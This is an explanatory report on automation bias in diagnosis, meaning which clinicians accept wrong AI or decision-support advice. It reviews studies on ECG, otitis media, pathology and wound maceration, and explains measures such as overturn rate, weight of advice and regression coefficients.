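# Which clinicians accept wrong AI advice in diagnosis: the evidence on skill, training, profession, gender and perceived benefit

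## What is automation bias in diagnosis, and why ask who is prone to it?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Researchers first discussed it in aviation. It matters in medicine because clinicians now use decision-support systems, software that gives a recommendation about a particular patient or image but leaves the decision to the clinician. Some clinicians accept wrong recommendations far more readily than others. Several studies have tried to find out which ones, including a German wound-care study of 210 nurses and physicians published in 2024.

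Suppose a physician reads an electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity, and correctly concludes that the patient is not having a heart attack. She then notices that the computer's interpretation at the top of the sheet is a heart attack. She looks again at part of the trace that had seemed normal and changes her mind. This is automation bias in the strict sense, because wrong advice led her to abandon a correct diagnosis. Medical papers call this an "accepted negative consultation"; a plainer term is "overturned correct diagnosis". If she had misread the trace in the same way on her own, her error would not count, because the computer would only have agreed with her.

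The physician made an error of commission by following wrong advice. An error of omission happens when a clinician misses something because the system did not flag it. The nursing article *Deciding with the machine* gives the example of a novice who delays reporting a patient's subtle deterioration because the software has raised no alert. Mosier and colleagues' formal definition, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, includes both errors and describes people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

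Omission and commission errors need not occur together. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, describes an aviation study with an omission rate of 55% and no commission errors, and two others in which commission errors were more common. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested prescribing software and found many errors of both kinds. Incorrect decision support raised omission errors by between 24.5% and 33.3%, depending on the task, and commission error rates were between 51.7% and 65.8%. A finding about who follows wrong advice therefore may not apply to who overlooks problems the software has missed. Nearly all the evidence on differences between clinicians in diagnosis concerns commission errors.

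### How often it happens

Most of the background figures come from two reviews. The earlier one is *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011). Goddard searched the literature in 2009 and 2010, well before the current generation of diagnostic AI, and included 74 studies from aviation, medicine and other fields. Two of the review's figures are still cited.

In four studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. Friedman and colleagues (1999) found that clinicians who consulted a computer went from right to wrong in 6% of cases and from wrong to right in 12%, a net gain of six percentage points. Berner and colleagues (2003) counted 21 overturned diagnoses in 272 cases, or 8%. Westbrook and colleagues (2005) reported 7%, while the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%. McKibbon and Fridsma (2006) reported 11%.

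These are percentages of all cases, including those in which the clinician received good information, so the rate at which clinicians yield to wrong advice must be higher. If a system errs in 20 of 100 cases and clinicians abandon seven correct diagnoses as a result, the reported figure is 7%, but they have yielded in seven of the 20 cases with wrong advice, or 35%. The share is also higher when counted only among answers that were correct at first. These made up 29% of answers in Westbrook's study, so 7% of all answers is about a quarter of them (own arithmetic).

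The 11% at the upper end of the range is also weaker evidence than it seems. McKibbon and Fridsma's clinicians looked things up in online resources of their own choosing and received no recommendation from a machine. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* reports that 23 clinicians answered 46 questions, 18 correctly before searching and 19 after, so 11% is only five answers. Westbrook's participants also used a search system, so only Friedman's 6% and Berner's 8% are evidence about software that offers diagnoses.

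People also change correct answers without any prompting. In *Net Improvement of Correct Answers to Therapy Questions After PubMed Searches*, McKibbon, Lokker and colleagues (2013) gave about 110 primary care physicians the same 14 yes-or-no questions twice. Between the two rounds, the physicians searched the medical literature on four of the questions. On those four, 41 of 222 initially correct answers became wrong, about 18%. On the rest, 4.0% of all answers went from right to wrong, which is about 6% of those that had been right (own calculation from the published rates). Some of the switching in any before-and-after study is therefore people changing their minds unprompted, and measuring how much requires a comparison group.

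Goddard's other number comes from four pooled experiments with comparison groups, three on ECG reading and one on spotting medication errors. Clinicians who had erroneous computer output were 26% more likely to decide wrongly than clinicians who had none. Later papers sometimes credit this result to the second review, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) does, but Goddard calculated it. The 26% is a relative increase. With the erroneous output, 231 of 427 decisions were wrong (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) without it, a gap of about 12 percentage points. The cases were evidently hard, given how often clinicians were wrong even without the output. The harm can still be serious. In one of the pooled ECG experiments, 17 of 56 residents who saw a wrong computer interpretation recommended urgently reopening the patient's arteries, compared with 5 of 49 who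 did not see it.

The second review, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), found that automation bias also occurs in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis, when the machine's output is hard to verify. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, had mostly held that the bias arises when an operator is juggling several tasks. The earlier review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that those conditions do produce complacency, the related habit of failing to monitor a machine while attending to something else. Lyell and Coiera's evidence was thin. Of 890 papers they kept 40, only six of them from health care, and few of the studies tested the bias statistically against a control condition.

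Newer work has not much changed the rough estimate of the effect's size. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate shown. The experts overturned correct assessments at a rate of about 7%, which is within Goddard's range of 6% to 11%. This agreement is mildly reassuring at best, given what went into that range, though Rosbach and colleagues take it as reassuring.

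### Why an average is not enough

Telling clinicians to ignore AI would avoid the harm from wrong advice but also lose the considerable benefit of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews trials in which AI support raised cancer detection in Swedish breast screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and, in one colonoscopy trial, raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. Clinicians may also do worse by relying on AI too little. In a trial of written diagnostic cases, physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Hospitals want clinicians who accept good advice and reject bad advice, so the question is which clinicians do both.

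The people who gain most from correct advice may also be the ones whom wrong advice harms most. Goddard found signs of this in the older literature, where inexperienced users made more automation errors but also improved the most overall. An experiment with mammography readers that Sánchez reviews is consistent with this. When the AI's suggestion was right, inexperienced readers were correct 79.7% of the time and very experienced readers 82.3%. When it was wrong, the figures were 19.8% and 45.5%.

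Novices do not always lose the most from wrong advice, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a system is right in 90 cases out of 100, a junior clinician would get 60% right unaided, and a senior would get 90% right. Assume that their unaided successes are spread evenly over the cases and that both always follow the system. The junior gains 36 correct diagnoses and loses 6, which raises her total from 60 to 90. The senior gains 9 and loses 9, so her total stays at 90. She loses more correct diagnoses than the junior because she would have got more of those cases right unaided. If the senior follows only a third of the wrong recommendations, she loses 3 correct diagnoses, compared with the junior's 6.

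So the damage depends on how many correct diagnoses a clinician would make alone and how readily she abandons them for wrong advice. Greater skill plausibly means she makes more correct diagnoses but abandons them less readily. Evidence on which effect is larger would help decide who should get such a system and what safeguards should come with it.

### Two ideas about who gives way

Predictions about individual clinicians mostly come from two sources. One is the theory of technology dominance, which Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton set out in 1998. As Rosbach and colleagues summarise it, people with little experience of a task are more prone to rely too heavily on an automated aid. This is presumably because rejecting a recommendation requires a reason to doubt it, such as a similar patient you remember or a feature of the image that doesn't fit, and a novice has fewer such reasons to draw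 on.

Goddard compared several models of reliance, judged this one the closest fit to the evidence, and based her hypotheses on it. She expected people with more experience of the task to rely on the system less and make fewer automation bias errors, and she expected harder tasks to increase both reliance and errors. She thought users familiar with the system would rely on it more, but not necessarily make more errors, since they might also have learned when it fails.

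The other idea, which the engineering psychologists John Lee and Neville Moray described in the early 1990s, is that people rely on a machine when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job unaided. A clinician with only moderate trust in a system may therefore still defer to it if she has even less confidence in herself, and a very confident one may overrule a system she considers excellent.

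The two ideas overlap because experienced people tend to be confident, but their predictions differ when someone has only experience or only confidence. Technology dominance predicts that a dermatologist with twenty years' practice who has come to doubt herself will resist bad advice, while the trade-off predicts that she may accept it. Both predictions are reversed for a very confident beginner. The trade-off also has a weakness, because confidence may not match skill. Someone who is confident and usually mistaken will reject plenty of wrong advice, but also the right advice that she needed.

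The results also depend on when researchers measure confidence. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI less, as Lee and Moray would expect, but those who were more confident while working with the AI relied on it more. The second result may still fit the trade-off, because seeing a machine's estimate can make people surer of their answer. Confidence measured at that point may therefore be partly an effect of the advice.

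Neither theory includes profession or gender as a factor. Under both, any difference between nurses and physicians, or between men and women, would have to come from differences in experience, confidence or trust.

Existing data often fit both ideas equally well. Dreiseitl and Binder (2005) studied physicians who used decision support to diagnose skin lesions. Less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when the system disagreed, which fits Arnold and Sutton's idea. Physicians who felt less sure of their diagnosis were also more likely to revise it, which fits Lee and Moray's. Finding out which characteristic matters requires comparing clinicians who differ in experience but are equally confident, or the reverse. There are rarely enough such pairs, so researchers use regression instead.

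### How to read a regression

A regression is an equation that predicts an outcome from several characteristics at once. Imagine a researcher who shows 200 clinicians ten wrong recommendations each and counts how many each person accepts. Fitting an equation to the (invented) data gives:

accepted errors = 5.0 − 0.1 × years of experience − 0.5 × certified

"Certified" is 1 for clinicians with a specialist certificate and 0 for everyone else. The numbers in front of the characteristics are called coefficients. For two clinicians with the same certification status, the coefficient of −0.1 means the equation predicts 0.1 fewer accepted errors for each extra year of experience, or one fewer for ten extra years.

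The −0.5 is an adjusted difference, the predicted gap between certified and uncertified clinicians with the same years of experience. It can differ greatly from the raw gap. If certified clinicians in this sample average ten more years of experience, the raw averages differ by 1.5 accepted errors, and experience accounts for 1.0 of that. The equation can adjust only for what the researcher measured. If certified clinicians are also more diligent, and nobody recorded diligence, the −0.5 still includes the effect of diligence.

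Any such estimate would differ with another 200 clinicians. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed the interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Suppose the interval around −0.5 runs from −1.1 to 0.1. The data are then compatible with certified clinicians accepting one fewer error in ten, but also with no difference. This result would not prove that certification makes no difference. The interval around Goddard's 26% ran from 11% to 44%, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is rather uncertain.

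When the outcome is a yes or a no, such as whether a clinician accepted a recommendation, researchers usually report an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40% of juniors and 20% of seniors accept a wrong recommendation, their odds are 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 and 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. The odds ratio is 0.67/0.25, or about 2.7, although juniors are only twice as likely to accept the recommendation. Reading an odds ratio as "times as likely" therefore exaggerates the effect when the outcome is common, as it usually is in this field. Goddard's pooled counts gave a risk 1.26 times as high, but the odds ratio from the same counts is about 1.6 (own arithmetic, without her weighting of the four studies).

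An interaction means that the effect of one characteristic depends on something else. Suppose our researcher mixes right and wrong recommendations and asks each clinician to rate her trust in the system from 1 to 5. If each extra point of trast raises acceptance of both right and wrong advice by 8 percentage points, there is no interaction, and trusting clinicians are simply more compliant. If it raises acceptance of right advice by 8 points and wrong advice by 1, the interaction is −7 points (1 minus 8), and trust does very little harm. Lee and Moray's trade-off alone predicts the first pattern, because a clinician weighing her trust against her confidence does not yet know whether the advice is right. Researchers cannot distinguish the two patterns if they show participants only wrong advice.

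## How is acceptance of wrong advice measured?

Studies use four main measures of whether clinicians accept wrong advice. Experienced clinicians can appear to resist wrong advice better than students do, or to lose more from it, depending on the measure.

### Four measures

The simplest is the false agreement rate:

false agreement rate = wrong recommendations that the final answer agrees with ÷ all wrong recommendations

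Researchers need only one answer per case, which keeps the test short, but they also count clinicians who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

How often clinicians agree with an AI can be a poor guide to how much it influences them. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, reanalysed four experiments in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The final answers agreed with the AI in 71% of decisions about knee MRI scans and 72% of decisions about spinal X-rays, but clinicians changed their answer to match the AI in 3% of the MRI decisions and 19% of the X-ray decisions. These figures cover right and wrong advice together, but clinicians can also agree with wrong advice because they had already made the same mistake.

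The rate of overturned correct diagnoses, or overturn rate for short, avoids this problem:

overturn rate = correct unaided diagnoses changed to wrong ones after wrong advice ÷ all correct unaided diagnoses followed by wrong advice

For this measure, every clinician must judge every case twice, first without the advice and then with it. This may affect the result, because clinicians who have just committed to an answer could be more reluctant to drop it than those who see the computer's reading from the start. Some papers report the opposite, the share of correct diagnoses that clinicians keep despite wrong advice, and call it "relative self-reliance".

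The 7% that Rosbach and colleagues reported for pathologists is, like Goddard's figures, a share of all decisions (38 of 560), including those where the AI was right. It is therefore not an overturn rate in this sense.

A third approach is to measure how far accuracy falls:

fall in accuracy = % correct without advice − % correct with wrong advice

If the same people judge the same cases twice, the fall in accuracy equals the right-to-wrong changes minus the wrong-to-right changes, as a share of all cases with wrong advice. Random changes of mind go in both directions, so they roughly cancel out in this measure, but they raise the overturn rate because it counts every right-to-wrong change. In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, which used this before-and-after comparison, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6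 among students when the AI was wrong.

Researchers can also measure accuracy without advice in a control group, as in the experiments that Goddard pooled. No clinician then has to see a case twice, but the researchers cannot tell which individual diagnoses the advice changed.

Other studies compare clinicians' accuracy when the advice is wrong with their accuracy when it is right. In the mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, inexperienced readers were about 60 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice. That gap overstates the harm from wrong advice if right advice raised their accuracy above its unaided level, as it presumably did.

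The weight of advice is for answers that are numbers, such as the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image:

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

Weight of advice is (F − I)/(A − I), where I is the initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI's estimate is 60% and she settles on 40%. Her weight of advice is (40 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 0.5, because she moved halfway to the AI's estimate. Staying at 20% would give 0, and adopting the AI's estimate would give 1. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way towards outside advice, and a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI, in which the average weight of advice was about 0.54.

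The formula has some awkward properties. It has no value when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. It is negative when someone moves away from the advice and greater than 1 when someone overshoots it. Researchers often replace such values with 0 or 1. Rosbach and colleagues instead used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1:

|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

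The variant ignores whether the pathologist moves toward the AI's estimate or away from it. If she drops from 20% to 10% after seeing the AI's estimate of 60%, her weight of advice is −0.25, but the variant gives 0.17, as if she had relied on the AI a little. If her first estimate matches the AI's and she then moves away from it, the variant gives 0.5 however small the move (own arithmetic). The pathologists made their two estimates two weeks apart, so some of their apparent reliance on the AI may be ordinary variation in their judgement.

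The weight of advice also doesn't show whether a diagnosis changed. Suppose the threshold for a genetic test is 25% tumour cells, the true figure is 40%, and the AI wrongly says 20%. One pathologist moves from 45% to 30% and another from 30% to 24%. Both have a weight of advice of 0.6, but only the second has wrongly moved the sample below the threshold. With a yes-or-no diagnosis, the weight can only be 0 or 1, so its average is the share of clinicians who switched to the AI's answer, among those who first disagreed with it.

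### One dataset, several rates

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to calculate several of these measures from the same decisions. The study tested 259 people in Sweden: 33 general practitioners, 148 doctors training in general practice and 78 medical students. They looked at 21 photographs of children's eardrums, for 30 seconds each, and chose between a normal eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum and an acute infection, which is a common reason for prescribing antibiotics.

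Immediately afterwards, the participants saw the same 21 images in a new order, with a probability for each diagnosis, supposedly from an AI. Nobody told them that one of the researchers had made up the probabilities. The correct diagnosis had the highest probability for 18 images, and a wrong one did for the other three. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%.

Three images and 259 participants make 777 decisions under wrong advice:

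| Unaided diagnosis | Final diagnosis | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 411 |
| Wrong | Right | 44 |
| Right | Wrong | 174 |
| Right | Right | 148 |

The final diagnosis was wrong in 585 of the 777 decisions, or 75% (this and the following rates were calculated for this report). The false agreement rate could be lower, because participants chose from three diagnoses and could be wrong without agreeing with the AI. Participants overturned 174 of the 322 diagnoses they had got right unaided, which is 54% of those diagnoses but only 22% of all decisions. Accuracy fell from 41% to 25%, a drop of 17 points when calculated from the unrounded rates.

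The Swedish participants gave up more than half of the correct diagnoses that the wrong advice contradicted. The 174 overturned diagnoses are only about 3% of all 5,439 decisions, however, so the participants would seem unusually resistant to wrong advice if it were measured as a share of all decisions, as in Goddard's figures.

The AI's wrong advice did not cause all of the 54%. Even when the AI was right, participants changed 284 of 3,132 correct diagnoses (9%) to wrong ones. That rate might well have been higher without any advice, since these participants changed their minds even though the AI had just agreed with them. The 9% is also only a rough guide, because the decision table implies a final accuracy of 78% on the 18 images with correct advice, but Hedman and colleagues report 83%. The numbers for wrong advice do match.

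The choice of images probably made the effect larger. Unaided, participants were right 41% of the time on the three images with wrong advice, compared with 67% on the other 18. Hedman and colleagues acknowledge that this made the AI's errors harder to detect and may have exaggerated automation bias. Clinicians presumably also give up their diagnosis more easily when they are unsure about an image. With only three such images, one for each diagnosis, a single unusual one could shift the results considerably.

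The difference in difficulty also makes it risky to compare right advice with wrong advice. The participants' final accuracy was 83% with right advice and 25% with wrong advice, a gap of 58 points. However, 26 of those points existed before anyone saw the AI's advice, because the three images with wrong advice were harder. Another 16 points came from the gain with right advice, and the remaining 16 (17 without rounding) came from the loss with wrong advice.

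### Which group comes out worst

The measures also rank the groups differently. The table shows results by years of clinical experience for the three images with wrong advice. The first two rows and the ratio are published figures, and the rest were calculated from them for this report.

| | Medical students | Up to 5 years | 6–10 years | 11 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct unaided | 35% | 40% | 42% | 56% |
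| Correct after wrong advice | 17% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Wrong after wrong advice | 83% | 76% | 73% | 64% |
| Published "automation bias" ratio | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Overturn rate implied by the ratio | 58% | 55% | 52% | 47% |
| Overturned diagnoses as a share of all wrong advice | 20% | 22% | 22% | 27% |
| Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | 18 | 16 | 15 | 20 |

The most experienced physicians had the lowest share of wrong final answers and the lowest overturn rate, but also the largest fall in accuracy and the most overturned diagnoses as a share of all wrong advice. They gave up a smaller share of their correct diagnoses than the students did, but they had been correct more often before seeing the advice.

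Wrong advice appears to have lowered accuracy by a similar amount in every group. Accuracy fell two percentage points more among participants with 11 or more years of experience than among students, but there were only 34 of these experienced participants. Their results are based on 102 decisions, so the difference amounts to about two decisions, which is too few to conclude that experience makes people more vulnerable.

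Hedman and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about the experienced physicians, that they "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions". The basis for this is the "automation bias" ratio, which they took from a framework that Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, developed for measuring how far an AI dominates human decisions. The ratio compares the correct diagnoses that clinicians gave up after wrong advice with those they kept. For all participants it is 174/148, or about 1.2. (The formula is strictly an odds ratio, but here the two are nearly identical.)

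Hedman and colleagues treat a ratio above 1 as a sign that the AI misled clinicians, but at a ratio of 1 clinicians have already given up half of their correct diagnoses. The experienced physicians' ratio was 0.9, so they gave up nine correct diagnoses for every ten they kept, or about 47%. If the AI had misled nobody, the ratio would be close to 0, or perhaps 0.1 if clinicians changed their minds unprompted at the 9% rate found under correct advice. The experienced physicians' accuracy also fell from 56% to 36%, a significant drop by the study's own statistical test. They were misled often, though probably less readily than the students.

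Campagner and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the 2023 framework, repeat this misunderstanding in their newer paper. They state that a ratio near or below 1 gives no significant indication of automation bias, and that the ratio equals 1 when clinicians keep none of their correct diagnoses. By their own formula, it equals 1 when clinicians keep half, and it grows without limit as the number they keep approaches zero. Their reports of "no significant evidence" of automation bias therefore mean only that clinicians did not clearly give up more than half of their correct diagnoses.

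Comparing responses to correct and wrong advice gives better evidence on the effect of experience. Hedman and colleagues published a second ratio, the number of errors that participants kept despite correct advice divided by the number they corrected. It was 1.1 for students and 0.68 for the most experienced physicians, so students corrected about 48% of their errors and the experienced physicians about 60% (own arithmetic). The experienced physicians apparently followed correct advice more often and wrong advice less often. However, the ratio depends on the part of the decision table that doesn't match the reported accuracy, so this result needs checking.

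### Measuring influence, and what it shows about expertise

Campagner and colleagues wanted measures of influence that distinguish persuasion from existing agreement. They applied these measures to four experiments: 12 radiologists reading knee MRI scans, 21 medical professionals reading ECGs, seven orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays, and 274 specialists and trainees assessing endoscopy videos. They report a total of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, but the participants listed for the separate studies add up to 314. About 12,000 of the decisions come from the endoscopy study, so the pooled results mostly reflect that study.

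Their main measure is the influence index:

influence index = agreement between the final answers and the AI − agreement between the first answers and the AI

Both agreement scores are corrected for chance, so 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. The index was 0.27 for the X-rays and 0.00 for the MRI scans, although raw agreement was almost the same in the two studies. The index measures how far people moved towards the AI, whether or not the AI was right, so a high score could come from clinicians learning a lot from good advice or accepting bad advice.

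Campagner and colleagues separate these by calculating "appropriate reliance". A decision counts as appropriate if the clinician corrects an error after good advice or ends up right despite bad advice. If she and the AI are both right throughout, the decision counts only if her confidence rises. If both are wrong throughout, it counts only if her confidence falls. "Appropriate influence" is the same score adjusted for chance.

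This scoring puts experts at a disadvantage. An expert who is right and completely confident cannot become more confident when the AI agrees with her, so she gets no credit for a correct decision. In the X-ray study, appropriate reliance was 0.53 for residents (doctors in specialist training) and 0.40 for sub-specialists, and Campagner and colleagues suggest that it declines with expertise. Some of that decline may be a result of the scoring.

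The contrast between novices and experts is clearest in the ECG study, where experts followed the AI less than novices did, whether it was right or wrong. When they received the AI's diagnosis without an explanation, the influence index was 0.41 for novices and 0.13 for experts. This report's approximate calculations from the published ratios imply that novices gave up nearly 40% of their correct diagnoses after wrong advice, compared with about 12% for experts, and that novices corrected nearly two thirds of their errors after right advice, compared with less than a quarter for experts. The advice roughly halved the novices' odds of a wrong diagnosis and barely changed the experts'.

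Even this contrast is uncertain, because there were only 21 participants. The automation bias ratio was 0.62 for novices (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 1.48) and 0.13 for experts (0.04 to 0.41). The intervals overlap, so the difference is not significant by the rule Campagner and colleagues use.

The X-ray results are weaker still, because they come from seven orthopaedists divided into three groups. The ratio was highest for specialists, at 0.52 (interval 0.10 to 2.64), compared with 0.15 for residents and 0.18 for sub-specialists. This weakly suggests that more training doesn't necessarily protect against accepting wrong advice.

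Campagner and colleagues also call many differences in agreement and influence significant based on intervals that seem far too narrow. Seven orthopaedists each read 12 images, giving 84 decisions in total. At 74% agreement, chance variation alone would give an interval of about nine points either way (own arithmetic). The published interval for the residents, who are only some of the seven, is 74% to 75%. Campagner and colleagues warn against generalising from the group comparisons, because they made many of them without correcting for the number of tests.

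The endoscopy study is large enough to give steadier estimates, and the differences between its groups are small. The ratio was 0.28 for trainees and 0.20 for specialists, so trainees gave up about 22% of their correct diagnoses after wrong advice and specialists about 17% (own arithmetic). The intervals overlap slightly. When Campagner and colleagues divided the same participants by unaided accuracy instead of professional status, the ratios were nearly equal, at 0.20 for the less accurate half and 0.21 for the more accurate half.

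## What did the wound-care study of 210 clinicians find?

The German wound-care study used the simplest of these measures, the false agreement rate, and looked at which clinicians had higher or lower rates. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, presented at a conference in Dresden in September 2024, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024) report that clinicians accepted fewer wrong recommendations if they diagnosed well unaided, had certified training in wound care, were physicians or were women. Clinicians who saw more benefit in the system accepted more wrong recommendations, and age made no difference. The paper leaves out some figures a reader would want, probably because it is short.

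Earlier research had linked automation bias to workload, time pressure, mental demand and familiarity with the system. Kücking and colleagues kept these factors out of the experiment because they wanted to know which characteristics of the clinicians themselves matter.

### Participants and task

The researchers emailed 1,893 German hospitals and also recruited registered nurses from study programmes at the two universities in Osnabrück. Between November 2023 and January 2024, 333 people took part, and the analysis covers the 210 who gave complete answers. Of these, 133 were nurses and 77 were physicians, and 120 were women and 90 were men. Ninety had certified wound care training, 139 were 40 or older, and 189 worked in inpatient care.

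That is one participant for every nine hospitals, so the volunteers may have been unusually interested in wounds or AI. More than a third of those who took part are also missing from the analysis. The questions about profession, gender and training came at the end, so the researchers probably could not check whether people who left early differed from those who finished.

The clinicians had to decide from a photograph whether the edge of a chronic wound was macerated. Maceration is the swelling and softening of tissue after prolonged contact with fluid, for example when a wound keeps leaking under its dressing. It can be a sign of delayed healing, and clinicians need to know about it when they choose a dressing. Kücking, Hübner and Busch (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, point out that it is also hard to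 verify with an objective test. For the 2024 study, experts from the university hospitals in Essen and Erlangen independently assessed every image beforehand, and a recommendation counted as "wrong" if it contradicted them.

Each participant first judged six images without AI. Their baseline diagnostic performance was the share of correct answers, from 0 to 1. They then judged six images with an AI recommendation next to each photograph. Kücking and colleagues don't state whether these were the same six images, and they don't report how many correct diagnoses participants overturned.

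Some of the same researchers had built the algorithm that the study cites. Hüsers, Hafer and colleagues trained it on photographs of diabetic foot ulcers (*Automatic Classification of Diabetic Foot Ulcer Images*, 2022), and it classified 69% of 108 test images correctly. They thought this was probably too low for fully automatic use and suggested that the system could instead enter a proposed answer in the wound record for a physician to accept or decline. Participants in the experiment had to do something close to this.

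The advice in the experiment was worse than that, because three of the six recommendations were wrong. A participant who always followed the system would have got half the images right, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Participants knew they would see recommendations, but nobody told them that some could be wrong. A hospital would presumably warn its staff about a system's error rate, so the participants may have been less suspicious than clinicians using such a system at work.

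### How the answers became a score

The outcome was each participant's average agreement with the three wrong recommendations, where accepting one counted as 1, being unsure as 0.5 and rejecting it as 0. A participant could therefore score 0.5 by accepting one, rejecting another and being unsure about the third, or by being unsure about all three. Counting unsure answers as 0.5 seems to have mattered little, because Kücking and colleagues got the same findings from an alternative outcome that counted only right and wrong answers.

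Each image is worth 0.33, or a third of the scale. One person's score is coarse because it can only be 0, 0.17, 0.33 and so on up to 1, but a group's average can fall between these values.

Participants agreed with about 1.2 of the three wrong recommendations on average, a score of about 0.39 (own arithmetic from the group averages). Clinicians who ignored the AI and guessed at random would average 0.5, so most participants did more than guess or obey the AI. The 0.39 also includes mistakes they would have made anyway. Between May and July 2024, a few months after this experiment, the same research group tested 481 clinicians without AI, who judged 79.3% of images correctly and 21% wrongly. If the 210 participants were about as good, wrong advice would account for a little under half of the 0.39. But the later test deliberately used clear cases, so the 210 may have made more mistakes than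 that unaided, in which case wrong advice would account for less of the score.

### The regression

Kücking and colleagues fitted one equation with six characteristics as predictors. Besides baseline performance, certified training, profession, gender and age, they included a score for perceived benefit, which combines participants' ratings of the system's effectiveness, efficiency and usefulness. Each rating ran from 1 to 7. People who gave a high rating on one question nearly always did so on the others, so combining them loses little. With the published coefficients, the equation is:

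false agreement rate = 0.600 − 0.247 × baseline performance + 0.025 × perceived benefit − 0.125 × certified − 0.091 × physician − 0.079 × female + 0.000 × age

The last column below converts each coefficient into the number of wrong recommendations accepted out of three (own arithmetic).

| Characteristic | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval | Wrong recommendations accepted, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
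| Baseline performance (0 to 1) | −0.247 | −0.406 to −0.088 | 0.12 fewer per extra image right out of six |
| Perceived benefit, per point | +0.025 | 0.007 to 0.043 | 0.08 more |
| Certified wound care training | −0.125 | −0.196 to −0.055 | 0.38 fewer |
| Physician rather than nurse | −0.091 | −0.164 to −0.017 | 0.27 fewer |
| Female rather than male | −0.079 | −0.149 to −0.010 | 0.24 fewer |
| Age, per year | less than 0.001 | −0.003 to 0.003 | no difference |

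Baseline performance has the largest coefficient, which compares a clinician who got all six unaided images right with one who got none right. Getting six right rather than three, a more realistic difference, lowers the predicted rate by 0.12, about as much as a certificate does. Perceived benefit has the smallest coefficient of the five that matter, but it applies to each point on the scale, so moving from the lowest rating to the highest raises the predicted rate by 0.15, or nearly half an image.

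Among otherwise similar clinicians who each saw three wrong recommendations, men would accept about a quarter of a recommendation more than women on average, or about one more in total for every four men. The confidence interval for this difference runs from almost zero to nearly half a recommendation per person. The interval for profession is about as wide and also comes close to zero at one end. The result for certified training is firmer, since the end of its interval closest to zero is still a sixth of a recommendation.

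Age had no detectable effect, though the study couldn't rule out a small one. At the ends of the interval, a 20-year age difference would lower or raise the rate by 0.06.

Kücking and colleagues also give standardised coefficients, so that characteristics measured on different scales can be compared. These express each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely values spread around their average. Certified training has the largest coefficient in absolute size (−0.257), followed by baseline performance (−0.201), profession (−0.181), perceived benefit (0.176) and gender (−0.162). These values are too close together and too uncertain to support a firm ranking.

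### What the equation predicts

Suppose a nurse is male, has no wound care certificate, got 80% of the unaided images right and rated the system's benefit at 4. His predicted rate is:

0.600 − 0.247 × 0.8 + 0.025 × 4 = 0.50

The equation predicts that the uncertified male nurse accepts half of the wrong recommendations. With a certificate, his predicted rate would be 0.38. For certified physicians with the same two scores, the rate would be 0.29 for a man and 0.21 for a woman. The gap between the uncertified male nurse and the certified female physician is 0.29, or nearly one image in three.

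These predictions are this report's own calculations and ignore age. They assume that "certified", "physician" and "female" are coded as 1 and their opposites as 0, and that the benefit score is an average from 1 to 7, because the paper doesn't specify either. The published group averages fit these assumptions. For example, if the average benefit rating was 4, the group averages imply an average baseline performance of about 0.73, which is plausible. Coding the categories as 1 and 2, another common choice, would require an average benefit rating above 7, which is impossible on a 1-to-7 scale.

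The equation has no interaction terms, so a certificate lowers the predicted rate by 0.125 for both nurses and physicians. If the sample included few certified female physicians, the 0.21 figure is mostly an extrapolation from other clinicians.

All six characteristics together explain 23.8% of the variation in false agreement between participants. The paper labels this number R, but the reported F statistic shows that it must be R², the share of variation explained. F compares the variation that an equation explains with the variation it leaves unexplained. With 210 participants and six predictors, an R² of 0.238 gives an F of about 10.6, and the paper reports 10.552. If 0.238 were R, R² would be only 0.057 and F would be about 2.

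An R² of 23.8% is respectable for a study of human judgement, but too low to identify which clinicians will accept wrong advice. Predicting the overall average for every participant gives a typical error of about 0.24. Using the equation reduces this to about 0.21, or roughly two thirds of an image (own arithmetic). Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because each clinician received only three wrong recommendations, so one unusual photograph can change a score by a third.

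### Why nurses and physicians look alike until the adjustment

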